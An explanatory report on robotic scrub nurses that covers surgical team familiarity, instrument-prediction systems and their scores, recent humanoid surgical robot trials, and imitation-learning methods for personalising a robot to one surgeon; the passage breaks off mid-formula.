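# Operating-room robots that learn one clinician's way of working, and what would make them safe

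## What does a scrub nurse do, and what depends on the surgeon?

A scrub nurse prepares, passes, takes back and counts the instruments during an operation, and a robotic scrub nurse does part of this work. Engineers have built prototypes that pick up an instrument and hold it out to the surgeon. Some respond to a spoken word or a hand signal, and others act on a computer's prediction of what the surgeon will need next. A more ambitious aim is a robot that adapts to one surgeon by learning from recordings of how that surgeon works, much as a nurse adapts over months of working with the same surgeon. Such personalised robots are still mostly a prospect, though researchers have tried them in simulation and on phantoms, which are artificial models of the body. What such a robot would have to learn depends on what the nurse does and how much of that varies between surgeons.

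### The people in the room

The scrub nurse works inside the sterile field, which consists of the patient's cleaned skin, the drapes, the instrument tables, and the gowned and gloved people who touch them. Mitchell (2012) describes the job as handing instruments and supplies to the surgeon and making sure that the team can account for all equipment at the end of the operation. In some countries a surgical technologist does this work. The circulating nurse works in the same room but outside the sterile field, opening packets, fetching missing items and keeping the record. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* (Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Chicago hospital where registered nurses may take either role, but technicians may only scrub.

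The surgical assistant, often a second surgeon or a trainee, stands at the table and helps with the operation itself, for instance by holding tissue out of the way. In laparoscopic surgery, which surgeons do through small cuts with a camera inside the body, someone also has to hold the camera. *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* (Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first assistant usually does this.

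### One instrument exchange

Removal of the gallbladder is a common laparoscopic operation and a favourite test case for robots. The surgeon works through trocars, hollow tubes that pass through the abdominal wall, and watches the instruments on a screen. In eight such operations at a Munich hospital, Wagner and colleagues counted an average of 24 instrument changes in about 30 minutes, or one every 75 seconds. Only four of them were in the left working trocar and twenty were in the right. Open joint surgery is busier still: *Surgical workflow simulation for the design and assessment of operating room setups*, a study of orthopaedic operating rooms, gives an average of 108 handovers from the main instrument table alone in seven knee replacements. (A handover here always means the passing of an instrument. When one nurse relieves another, that is a changeover.)

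One example of the scrub nurse's work is the change from clip applier to scissors. The surgeon has exposed the cystic duct and the cystic artery, the two structures that lead into the gallbladder, and has to close both before cutting them. Each usually gets two clips on the side that stays in the patient and one on the side that comes out. The scrub nurse follows this on the screen and has the scissors in hand by the time the last clip closes. This is called anticipation, which means predicting the next instrument or action before anyone asks for it. The surgeon draws the clip applier out of the right trocar and says "scissors", makes a sign, or opens a hand without looking up. (*Gestonurse*, a description by the Taiwanese robotics centre iCeiRA of a robot that reads surgeons' hand signals, describes these signals as part of standard practice.) The nurse takes the clip applier with one hand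 and with the other places the scissors in the surgeon's palm, turned to go straight into the trocar. Meanwhile, the camera holder keeps the duct in view.

The surgeon cuts and returns the scissors by the same route. The scrub nurse wipes them, checks that they are whole and puts them back in their place on the table, ready for the next use and easy to find at the count. If clips run low, the circulating nurse opens another packet and records it.

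### What is the same for everyone

Some of this work does not depend on who is operating. Scissors that are no longer sterile must leave the field. The nurse counts instruments, needles and swabs even if the surgeon dislikes the delay, which also makes the nurse an independent check on the surgeon. Staff pass blades and needles the way the hospital prescribes, often in a tray, so that two people never hold the same sharp object at once. When one scrub person takes over from another, the University of Toledo's hospital policy *Intra Operative Hand Off Communication* (2022) requires the outgoing person to tell the incoming one which drugs and specimens are on the field, what allergies the patient has and what is likely to happen next. In a robot, rules like these would belong among the fixed limits on force, speed, space and sterile procedure that no user's preferences can change.

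### What varies with the surgeon

Even the clip-and-scissors exchange varies with the surgeon's habits. Wagner and colleagues report that the number of clips depends on the surgeon's preference as well as the patient's anatomy, and that surgeons differ over when they pack the detached gallbladder into its retrieval bag. One surgeon wants a curved instrument handed over with the tip up, and another wants it down. Surgeons also use different words and signs, and "the long one" may be clear to a nurse who has worked with the speaker for a year. They differ in how close to the tissue they want the assistant to hold the camera, and in whether they want it to follow every movement or stay still.

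Operations also differ because of the patient's anatomy and the hospital's standard practice. An awkward duct may need an extra clip whoever is operating. The Munich hospital places a drain after gallbladder removal as standard practice, but not all hospitals do. A nurse or robot that had seen only one surgeon operate on a handful of patients in a single hospital could easily mistake the effects of anatomy or hospital practice for the surgeon's own preference.

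Nurses carry much of this knowledge in their heads. *Governance in operating room nursing* (Riley and Manias, 2005) is an ethnographic study, based on close observation of operating room nurses at work in Australia. Riley and Manias found that nurses know individual surgeons' technical requirements and relation to time, and have what they call deep knowledge of the surgeon's "soul". They argue that this knowledge ranks low in the official hierarchy but gives nurses real influence over how an operation goes. If they are right, a robot that took over the knowledge would also take over some of the influence.

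### Preference cards

Hospitals already record some of a surgeon's preferences on a preference card, which lists the equipment and tools that the surgeon needs for a given procedure. Staff set up the room from these cards, but the cards often go out of date. Surgeons often add items and teams rarely review the list, according to *Sustainable Healthcare*, a 2026 account of waste reduction in a hospital system. According to *Updating the Surgical Preference List*, a 2018 editorial, many hospitals keep paper folders that are out of date, incomplete or ambiguous, and the lists can themselves cause errors. Several institutions have responded by moving to one list per department, including for laparoscopic gallbladder removal, accepting less personalisation to reduce costs and improve safety.

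A surgeon's preference card can list far more items than an operation uses. *Evaluation of a Novel System for RFID Intraoperative Cardiovascular Analytics* compared the items requested for each case with the items used. Teams requested 221 on average and used a quarter of them. An experienced specialist who knew each surgeon's preferences set out about 139, and the teams used about 40 percent of those. The specialist came much closer than the card did, but still put out more than twice what the operation needed. Some of that surplus is deliberate, because staff want tools within reach for an emergency. A learning system that set out only what past operations used would remove those emergency tools.

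A card also covers only what should be in the room. The nurse decides which way round to pass the scissors and how long before the last clip closes to pass them.

### Does it matter whether the nurse knows the surgeon?

In *Strengthening Teams in the OR*, Tuttle, a lead surgical technologist in North Carolina, distinguishes two advantages of an experienced team: its members have done the same procedures many times, and they know the surgeon. Most research has trouble separating the two. Wagner and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that novice scrub nurses anticipate less well, pass instruments more slowly and make more errors than experienced ones. That difference mainly reflects skill. For personalisation, the relevant measure is how much a skilled nurse gains by knowing a particular surgeon.

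Surgery tends to be faster when the team is more familiar with one another, which researchers usually measure by counting past operations together. *A Systematic Review of Operative Team Familiarity on Metrics of Efficiency* (Witmer, Dhiman and colleagues, 2022) covered 15 studies and 24,340 operations. More familiar teams were faster by about half a standard deviation, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 1.00, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. Results for patients' health, material waste and team satisfaction were mixed.

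The most careful estimate for surgeon and scrub nurse pairs is much smaller. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues analysed 33,374 non-robotic operations at one US hospital between 2017 and 2023. They counted how many cases each pair had shared in the previous six months and adjusted for individual staff members, so that one person's speed or skill would not be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. About 13 more shared cases were associated with operations that were 2 to 4 minutes shorter. In knee replacement, where durations vary less, the difference was around one minute. Familiarity between surgeon and circulating nurse had a smaller and less consistent effect, and familiarity between the two nurses had no detectable effect.

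They present the result as causal if their diagram of what influences what is correct. The weak point is their assumption that the nurse manager, who assigns nurses by hand, generally does not consider patients' characteristics. The researchers had no data on those characteristics. If the manager saves a surgeon's regular nurse for the difficult cases, the true benefit is larger than the estimate, and if the regular nurse gets the routine ones, it is smaller. The team also left out pairs with fewer than five shared cases, so the estimate is a poor guide to a nurse's first day with a surgeon, when there is most to learn.

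Some evidence suggests that the early cases matter most, but it concerns surgical assistants rather than scrub nurses. Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"*, discuss a study of 8,546 operations by Stelzl and colleagues, in which complications fell markedly over a surgeon and assistant's first 15 operations together. Sheng and colleagues praise the study but note that, because it was observational, it cannot show that familiarity caused the fall.

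The importance of familiarity between surgeon and scrub varies by operation and health system. Parker, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Surgical Team Familiarity on Length of Procedure*, used five years of records from 14 hospitals in two health systems. For knee replacement, familiarity between surgeon and scrub mattered more to the length of the procedure than familiarity between any other pair in both systems. For lumbar laminectomy, an operation on the lower spine, this was true in only one system.

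A relief nurse who takes over during an operation arrives knowing less about both the case and the surgeon. In *Intraoperative Scrub Nurse Handoffs Are Associated With Increased Operative Times*, Kaidi, Hammoor and colleagues (2021) reviewed 2,141 hip and knee replacements and found that these handoffs were associated with longer operations, after adjustment for patient characteristics.

| Scrub nurse changeovers | Knee replacement | Hip replacement |
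|---|---|---|
| One | 3.89 minutes longer | 6.20 minutes longer |
| Two or more | 15.99 minutes longer | 18.52 minutes longer |

The larger numbers probably overstate the effect of changeovers. Scrub nurses at that hospital changed over about every two hours for mandatory breaks, and the average operation lasted a little under two hours, so an operation that ran long for any reason would have more changeovers. This surely explains some of the association, but the study cannot show how much. Relief nurses were also sometimes not orthopaedic specialists, so differences in general skill may explain some of it too.

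Part of the problem with changing scrub staff during an operation may be that information gets lost. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, researchers observed 120 changeovers at two teaching hospitals. Scrub staff left out 19.5 percent of the information they should have passed on, and 12.1 percent once they had a checklist. The checklist therefore fixed some of the problem without anyone having to learn a surgeon's habits. Familiarity may still reduce the need to talk. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* (Lee, Greenway and Schutz, 2024) reviews 25 papers, several of which link familiarity to fewer spoken exchanges between surgeon and scrub nurse in robot-assisted surgery, where the surgeon sits at a console away from the table.

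Studies of "preferred" staff are the closest evidence on whether the surgeon's own choice of nurse helps, and their findings conflict. *Assessment of Team Dynamics and Operative Efficiency in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* (2023) covers 641 joint replacements by five surgeons. A preferred surgical technician was associated with 12.6 fewer minutes of room time in knee replacements, while a preferred sales representative from the implant maker was associated with 26 to 30 more minutes. Surgeons may request a trusted representative when they expect a difficult case, and this kind of selection could bias the technician figure too. Cahan, Cousins and Amanatullah (2021) found no significant time saving from preferred staff other than residents.

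Evidence on patients' health mostly concerns whole teams or pairs other than the surgeon and scrub nurse. *Operating room organization and surgical performance*, a systematic review, lists five studies that found fewer complications when teams were stable. In *Evaluating the impact of operative team familiarity*, cardiac patients whose surgeon and anaesthesiologist knew each other well had about 11 percent lower odds of death or serious complications within 30 days. In *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon's Stress in the Operating Room*, Awtry, Skinner and colleagues (2024) recorded the heart rhythms of 37 French surgeons and found slightly lower stress when they had spent more hours with the same assisting surgeon.

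The figures linking familiarity or changeovers to operating time come almost entirely from observational studies, and none of those studies isolates the effect of knowing the order and timing of instruments, which is what a robot would copy. A familiar nurse anticipates better but may also speak up sooner or put the surgeon at ease, and these effects can't be separated by counting shared cases. A fair guess is that the whole relationship saves a few minutes per operation. A robot that learned only the order and timing of instruments could save some fraction of that.

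### Three kinds of adaptation

A robot might learn these things from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. A generic model learns from many people's data and works the same way for every user. Personalisation means changing the robot's behaviour to fit one identified person. A profile stores that person's way of working as settings or learned parameters.

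People use "adaptive" to mean three different things. Suppose, for example, that a surgeon always places one more clip than most colleagues do.

- *A setting the user chooses.* Before the operation somebody enters the extra clip, and the robot waits for it. This is the preference card in software. Anyone can read the entry and correct it.
- *Reaction to the stage of surgery.* The robot follows the video, recognises that clipping is under way and offers scissors at the point where surgeons in its training data usually wanted them. The Munich system works like this. It reacts to events from second to second but holds nothing about the individual, and scissors are among the instruments it predicts worst.
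- *Learning a person's habits.* The robot has demonstrations from this surgeon's earlier operations, and its policy has shifted so that it holds out the clip applier once more. Nobody typed in a number, and there may be no line in the profile where a nurse could look it up.

We can tell the last two apart by changing the surgeon while keeping the picture on the screen the same. A generic model still offers the same instrument, while a personalised one may offer another.

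A generic model can still reflect the habits of the hospital where it was trained. A model trained only in Munich would tend to fetch a drain at the end of the operation, even for a visiting surgeon who never uses one, because it doesn't take into account who is operating.

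## What can robotic scrub nurses do without knowing the surgeon?

Most robotic scrub nurses work the same way for every surgeon. Personalising them is useful only if knowing the surgeon would prevent some of the robots' mistakes.

### From spoken requests to prediction

One of the earliest robotic scrub nurses was meant to store each surgeon's preferences. Penelope, which the physician Michael Treat developed in New York in the mid-2000s, was a wheeled cart with a robot arm, speech recognition and a camera system for finding instruments. Relias Media's *Will robot Penelope replace a scrub nurse?*, written while the robot was awaiting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes how the arm would lay out the 12 instruments most likely to be needed and hand them over on spoken request. Treat said that Penelope would also record what each surgeon normally used. If a surgeon who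 usually wanted a Crile clamp asked for something else, the robot would ask whether the surgeon had meant the clamp. Staff could copy these records to a robot in another hospital. The article relies on the developer's account and gives no measurements, so it shows that the idea of a surgeon's profile is about twenty years old, but not whether Penelope's profiles worked.

Later teams mostly set aside the surgeon's habits and worked on how the surgeon should request instruments. Gestonurse, a robot from 2012, responded to hand signals. In *An eye-tracking based robotic scrub nurse*, Ezzat, Kogkas and colleagues (2021) cite an accuracy of 95 percent for it in trials, but object that hand gestures disrupt the surgeon's work and that speech recognition fails in noisy operating theatres. With their own robot, the surgeon wore eye-tracking glasses and requested an instrument by looking at its picture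 on a screen for 1.6 seconds, long enough to keep a stray glance from setting off the arm.

Ten surgeons tried the robot on pig colons outside the body, cutting out a section and sewing the ends together. Each did the task once with a human scrub nurse and once with the nurse and the robot. The robot never brought the wrong instrument, but its median delivery time was 6.1 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a nurse working without it. The surgeons' frustration score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22 to 51.5, and all ten said that looking away at the screen disturbed the flow of the task. The task took about three and a half minutes longer on average with the robot. Ezzat and colleagues call the robot "non-inferior" because this difference was not statistically significant, but that is too generous, since a trial with ten surgeons can easily miss a real difference of that size.

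A group at Tokyo Women's Medical University worked on the last part of the instrument exchange. Its third-generation robot detects when the surgeon has withdrawn an instrument, brings the next one and puts the tip into the tube that leads into the body. According to a summary of *Enhancing surgical efficiency with an automated scrub nurse robot*, users in laboratory tests with stand-ins looked away from the operating field for an average of 0.41 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds with the previous robot.

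By 2024 learned models could also control the arm itself. *RoboNurse-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and words into robot movements. The surgeon names one of six similar-looking instruments and holds out a hand. Before training on handovers, the robot succeeded in 30 percent of trials. After training, it succeeded in every trial when the hand rested on the table, in 95 percent when the hand moved during the handover, and in 90 percent with instruments that were new to it. The 648 training demonstrations came from scripted programs rather than nurses, so they contained no individual's way of working for the robot to learn. The trials took place on a bench, and the robot still had to wait for the surgeon's request.

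### How the Munich system predicts an instrument

The robot at the Munich hospital is meant to start before the surgeon asks for an instrument. *Versatile end effector for laparoscopic robotic scrub nurse* (Wagner, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) explains the mechanical reason. The robot has only one arm, so it can't take back one instrument while handing over another. It holds out the new instrument first and releases it when the surgeon pulls harder than a set force. The surgeon puts the used instrument down in a marked zone, and the arm clears it away afterwards. The arm is also slow, so starting only after a request would delay the surgeon.

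The prediction software, which Wagner and colleagues described in 2024, uses only the laparoscopic video. It takes one frame per second, and three networks turn each frame into numbers. One network, trained to recognise 12 instruments, 11 phases of the operation and 11 actions, summarises the whole picture. Another marks where each instrument is, and the third outlines organs and the tips and shafts of instruments. To measure how much each network contributed, the researchers replaced that network's output with zeros. The overall score fell by 33 points without the summary of the whole picture, by 7 without the instrument positions, and by less than half a point without the outlines.

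A temporal model then uses the sequence of frames up to the present to estimate the phase of the operation and the next instrument for each of the surgeon's two working trocars. The sequence is important because a single frame of a clip on the cystic duct does not show how many clips the surgeon placed before it. Many video models use later frames to interpret earlier ones, which is impossible during a live operation, so the team modified theirs to use only current and earlier frames.

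The last step checks the predicted instrument against the phase of the operation. A table of ones and zeros, drawn from surgical knowledge, records which instruments surgeons normally use in each phase. The software multiplies its instrument estimates by this table and then by its phase estimates, which lowers the score of instruments that don't fit the phase. For example, a retrieval bag should score low while the surgeon is still clipping the duct. This probably helps with most surgeons, but it assumes the usual order of the operation, so a surgeon who works in a different order would benefit less or might even be worse off.

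The prediction also has to come at the right time. The software should name the next instrument within a prediction window that runs from six seconds before the current instrument disappears from the picture to one second after. During a resting window before that, it should name nothing, because a false start would leave the slow arm holding the wrong instrument when the right request came. Predictions at other times do not affect the score, because Wagner and colleagues reason that movements then are unnecessary but do not harm the workflow. A surgeon standing next to an arm that kept reaching for instruments might find it disruptive, and the published score would not show the problem.

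Medical experts labelled 50 recorded gallbladder removals from the hospital. The team trained the model on 34 of them, used 8 to adjust its settings and kept 8 for the final test. Each operation had about 24 instrument changes, so the test covered roughly 190. The team trained the networks that find instruments and organs on another 12 recordings.

### What a score of 71.5 percent means

The overall result was an F1 score of 71.5 percent. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the robot's offers that are right, and recall is the share of the needed instruments that the robot offers in time. F1 is their harmonic mean:

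F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose surgeons need scissors 20 times, and the robot offers them 10 times and is right 8 times. Its precision, the share of its offers that are right, is 80 percent. Its recall, the share of times surgeons get the scissors they need without asking, is 40 percent. Together these give an F1 of 53 percent. F1 is a reasonable way to compare models because it penalises both robots that offer too much and robots that hardly offer anything, but it is not the share of handovers that go right.

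Wagner and colleagues are unclear about this when they write that the robot can autonomously manage 71.54 percent of anticipation and handover tasks. The closest figure to what they describe is the recall, 70.3 percent, so the number is only slightly off. They also leave out the precision, 77.2 percent, which matters more. In an average operation with 24 changes, this recall and precision would mean very roughly 17 correct offers and 5 that were wrong or too early. The study also reports an accuracy of 88.3 percent, but that figure includes all the instruments that the software correctly did not name.

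A bigger gap between the claim and the evidence is that the researchers scored predictions on recordings of the eight test operations, so no surgeon took an instrument from the robot. They have shown the robot itself only in simulated surgery. The score doesn't measure how often the arm would have arrived in time, or how surgeons would have reacted to being offered the wrong instrument.

### Where a generic model fails

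Results vary greatly between instruments, which the average does not show. Wagner and colleagues report the following F1 scores, listed with the circumstances they mention for each.

| Instrument | F1 (percent) | When the surgeon needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigator, left trocar | 95.7 | Mostly at the change from one phase to the next |
| Grasper, left trocar | 95.7 | Mostly at the change from one phase to the next |
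| Coagulation suction tube | 77.8 | Often, while preparing tissue |
| Drain | 77.1 | Once, usually at the end |
| Clip applier | 75.7 | Timing depends on the surgeon's preference |
| Biopsy forceps | 68.5 | Often, while preparing tissue |
| Retrieval bag | 54.1 | Once, at a time the surgeon chooses |
| Scissors | 34.5 | After the last clip, and the number of clips varies |
| Irrigator, right trocar | 16.6 | Occasionally, for bleeding or smoke |

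The model scores 77 percent on the drain, which comes at a fixed point in the operation, and 54 percent on the retrieval bag, which comes when the surgeon decides to pack the gallbladder. Surgeons at this hospital use each of them once per operation, so the model had about the same number of examples of both. Rarity therefore can't explain the difference, which the researchers attribute to the surgeon's choice of timing.

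To time the scissors correctly, the model has to predict whether the clip it has just registered is the last. The surgeon may add another out of preference or because of the patient's anatomy. Knowing who is operating would help the model anticipate the surgeon's habits but not an awkward duct. Wagner and colleagues did not measure how much of the error comes from each. They gave the model no information about who was operating and published no scores by surgeon, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

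Surgeons asked for the irrigator in the right trocar only three times in the eight test operations, to deal with bleeding or with smoke from coagulation. A profile of the surgeon would not help the robot predict when a vessel will bleed. A surgeon might have a habit of rinsing early, but three requests are far too few to reveal one. More recordings of bleeding, from any surgeon, would help, or the robot could simply respond quickly to a spoken request.

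So personalisation could at best improve the predictions for the bag, the scissors and perhaps the clip applier, which makes the possible gain modest. The bag accounts for one change in about 24. The study doesn't give the number for the scissors, but if they account for two, predicting both instruments perfectly would raise the overall score from 71.5 to about 79 percent. A real profile would gain less, because anatomy causes some of the errors. Gallbladder removal is highly standardised, so the benefit could be larger in operations where surgeons differ more.

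Some of this gain might also be available without a profile. A model with a good memory of the current operation could record that the surgeon put three clips on the duct and predict the same for the artery. Because that prediction would draw only on the last few minutes, it would work for a surgeon new to the robot.

The scores are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The researchers trained the model ten times from different random starting points, and the scissors score varied by about 10 points between runs. That variation comes only from the training. A different set of eight patients and surgeons could change the scores more, particularly for instruments that surgeons use once per operation. The model is from 2024, and newer video models would probably do better with what is visible on the screen.

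Wagner and colleagues treat surgeons' preferences as something for the robot to learn, but they also present more standardised operations as one of its benefits. In their survey of 50 surgeons in German clinics, respondents named a lack of standardised processes as a frequent problem, alongside staff shortages and lack of prior knowledge. A robot that always offers the usual instrument at the usual moment nudges surgeons towards the usual way of working, whereas a personalised robot would help each surgeon keep their own. A hospital would have to decide which it wants, though it may well have no preference about the timing of the retrieval bag.

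### Where things stand in late 2026

Robotic scrub nurses do not appear to be in routine hospital use anywhere in late 2026, though there may have been individual trials on patients. In *Scalpel, please*, a review of how surgeons communicate with these robots, Riener, Hjalmarson and Luo (2025) still call them "an emerging technology". The most prominent results of 2026 concern humanoid robots, most of which were teleoperated, meaning a person controlled their movements from a console or headset. Teleoperation tests whether the robot's body is strong, precise and compact enough for the work, but not whether the robot can decide what to do.

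In February 2026, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues) reported that a humanoid robot had held the endoscope while a surgeon opened a sinus behind a cadaver's nose. The robot was a Unitree G1, a small and relatively cheap commercial model, and a trained researcher moved its arm with a headset and hand controllers. The view stayed steady and the surgeon finished the procedure, but saw signs that the endoscope was pressing too hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have been risky in a living patient. The researchers could not tell whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience caused the problem. The same surgeon was particularly interested in the idea of a robot that picks up and passes instruments, and thought it more feasible than a robot that operates.

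The best-known humanoid study, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026), describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs. A surgeon controlled a Unitree G1 robot from a console. Both operations succeeded without a switch to conventional surgery, although the second involved a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. The surgeon's active console time fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second. The team had to set up, recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first and four times in the second. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one of its arms aside and placed the clips with ordinary laparoscopic instruments. They pulled gloves over the robot's arms for sterility, which would not be good enough for human patients.

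Liang and colleagues write that humans did most of the assisting in both operations, and that a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first. UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, gives the humanoids a larger role, saying that two of them performed one of the operations side by side. The bench tests do not support the claim, made in the announcement by Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, that the humanoid is as precise as a specialised surgical robot. The humanoid's instrument tip followed a straight line to within about 1.3 millimetres but missed a circle by about 10 millimetres, whereas surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre. In a standard training exercise, 13 surgeons took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid and 118 seconds with the da Vinci Xi, a commercial surgical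 robot.

A humanoid robot that holds surgical tools still needs a remote operator even to change them. *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) presents a teleoperated method and argues that teleoperation will remain the most reliable approach until autonomous exchange matures.

Autonomous assistants exist too, but so far they work away from patients or outside the sterile field. *The Robotic Circulating Nurse* describes a mobile robot, built by the Technical University of Munich and its partners, that carries out tasks by itself in the non-sterile part of the operating room. Researchers at Johns Hopkins test surgical robots in digital replicas of operating rooms before moving them into physical ones, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). The replicas let the researchers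 try situations unfamiliar to the robot.

The autonomous system closest to a scrub nurse's work is RoboAssist, another Unitree G1, which fetches supplies from a sterile table and hands them to a surgeon in a simulated operation. *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to plan the robot's tasks. The plan keeps what the surgeon seems to be doing separate from what the robot will do. The robot may fetch gauze based on a prediction about the surgeon, but when a handover depends on the surgeon having finished a step, it waits until speech or the cameras confirm that the step is done. A wrong prediction should therefore usually lead to a wasted trip rather than the wrong item in the surgeon's hand.

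RoboAssist delivered a single object correctly in 14 of 15 trials and completed a whole series of deliveries in 6 of 7, only one more than a simpler planner. The results are more informative for trials in which the surgeon changed the order of the deliveries partway through. RoboAssist succeeded in 13 of 16 of these, while a fixed script failed every time. The safety tests were also small. The robot reacted to an abnormal force within about 20 milliseconds, but the vision-based monitor that is supposed to keep it clear of the surgeon took 4.8 seconds on average to respond, during which a surgeon's hand can move a long way.

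Jia and colleagues' RoboAssist is flexible because it responds to requests and uses general knowledge of the workflow. It has no profile of the person it is helping, so a surgeon who always wants the gauze before the scissors may have to ask for them in that order in every operation.

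## How can a robot learn one clinician's way of working from demonstrations?

A robot could learn from recordings of earlier operations that a surgeon always wants the gauze before the scissors. Engineers would need a way to turn those recordings into a policy and a way to keep each surgeon's habits separate. They have several candidate methods for both, but nobody appears to have shown that any of them works for a scrub nurse's job in a real operation. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, 20 of which identified matching surgeons' preferences as a challenge.

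The methods come from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy on demonstrations. Researchers often test them on a robot working alone. Assistance is harder because demonstrating it takes two people.

### Recording a response

A scrub nurse's movements make sense only as responses to the surgeon's. *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room* (2017) describes the exchange of instruments as turn-taking, in which the nurse judges when to act from cues as slight as the surgeon leaning forward or looking at an instrument. A robot that copied the nurse's arm movement perfectly would be useless if it moved at the wrong moment. A policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For a robot assistant, the state has to include the surgeon's hands, words and recent actions as well as the instruments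 on the table.

The surgeon also adapts to the nurse. A surgeon who works with a slow nurse may get used to asking early, and a robot trained on those recordings would treat the early requests as the surgeon's habit, even though the surgeon might drop it after a week with a faster assistant.

Hospitals record little of this. Laparoscopic video can teach a model which instrument comes next and when, as in Munich, but it doesn't show how the nurse passes it. Even the surgeon's movements mostly go unrecorded. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) notes that a teleoperated robot logs instrument motion as a by-product, while hand-held surgery leaves only the endoscope video. Its solution is a small logger mounted on the surgeon's ordinary instrument. *SurgVIL* (2026) combines plentiful surgical video with motion data from a robot working on phantoms. On two tasks,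 the added video helped policies handle animal tissue and unfamiliar settings. Both projects capture the motion of the surgeon's instruments, but for a robot to learn handovers, someone would have to track the nurse's and surgeon's hands together.

### Behavioural cloning: copy the action

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a long list of examples: in this state, the person did that. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, by minimising

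L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of state and action. If the nurse passed scissors and the policy had given scissors a probability of 0.8, that moment adds 0.22 to the total. If the policy had given them only 0.3, it adds 1.20, so training corrects the policy more strongly where it gave the nurse's choice a low probability.

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used cloning to teach a cheap robot arm to catch the loose thread after each of a surgeon's stitches and hold it taut, as a surgical assistant does. One person steered the arm through 160 demonstrations on a silicone phantom while another did the surgeon's part. The recordings totalled less than an hour. The best of four policies was π0, a large model that other researchers had trained on data from many robots. It caught the thread in 65 percent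 of tests after 64 demonstrations and in 75 percent after all 160. When a surgeon sewed the phantom, it completed 23 of 25 stitches. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants.

The same person steered the arm in every demonstration to keep the style of movement consistent. The resulting policy copies one assistant but isn't fitted to one surgeon. A cloned policy can also learn to rely on the wrong cues. When Wang and colleagues removed the blue drape around the phantom, the success rates of two smaller policies trained from scratch fell from 50 and 65 percent to 10 percent. At least one of them had apparently been using the background to judge distance.

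Errors in cloning also compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next action is a little worse, and the errors build up. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that when a robot learns movements, a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and the physical system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Errors grow much more slowly when the policy chooses from a short list, such as the instruments that could come next. Plain cloning is therefore likely to be more reliable for choosing the instrument than for moving the arm.

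A robot copies movements better if it commits to several steps at a time, which engineers call action chunking, or if the demonstrations cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both methods. Wider coverage is hard to arrange in surgery, where a nurse should not make mistakes on purpose to teach a robot how to recover.

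### Inverse reinforcement learning: infer the goal

Instead of copying what the nurse did, a robot can work out what the nurse was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function c(s, a), a score for how undesirable each action is in each state, that makes the demonstrated behaviour look better than the alternatives. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from, the computer chooses c to maximise

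min over π of ( E_π[c(s, a)] − H(π) ) − E_expert[c(s, a)]

Here E_π[c] is the expected total cost of a policy π, and E_expert[c] is the cost of the expert's actions. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and including it favours policies that are no more deterministic than necessary. The expression is large when even the best other policy has a higher cost than the expert's behaviour. Once the computer has a cost function, it finds a policy by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and keeping those that lower the cost.

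A simpler version uses a reward, which is a cost function with the sign reversed, built from a few features: R(s) = w · φ(s). For a robotic scrub nurse, the features φ might include the seconds a surgeon waits with an open hand, the number of wrong instruments the robot offers, and how close the arm comes to the surgeon's shoulder. The weights w would describe the surgeon's preferences. A surgeon who hates waiting but doesn't mind the arm coming close would have a large negative weight on the first feature and a small one on the last. A nurse could read these weights, and they would still apply if staff moved the instrument table to the other side of the patient, where a copied arm movement would be useless.

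This method requires an engineer to choose the features. Ho and Ermon explain that if the features can't express the expert's real goal, the resulting policy may not resemble the expert at all. The method also needs a great deal of practice, because many versions repeat the reinforcement learning each time they adjust the cost function. The robot can't practice on patients, so it would need a simulated surgeon who reacts much as the real one does. Building that simulation requires much of the knowledge that the robot is supposed to acquire.

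Rankings can replace perfect demonstrations. A recording of a real nurse includes fumbles, and cloning copies them. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, learned a reward from flawed demonstrations by comparing them in pairs. The model sets the probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i at

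exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

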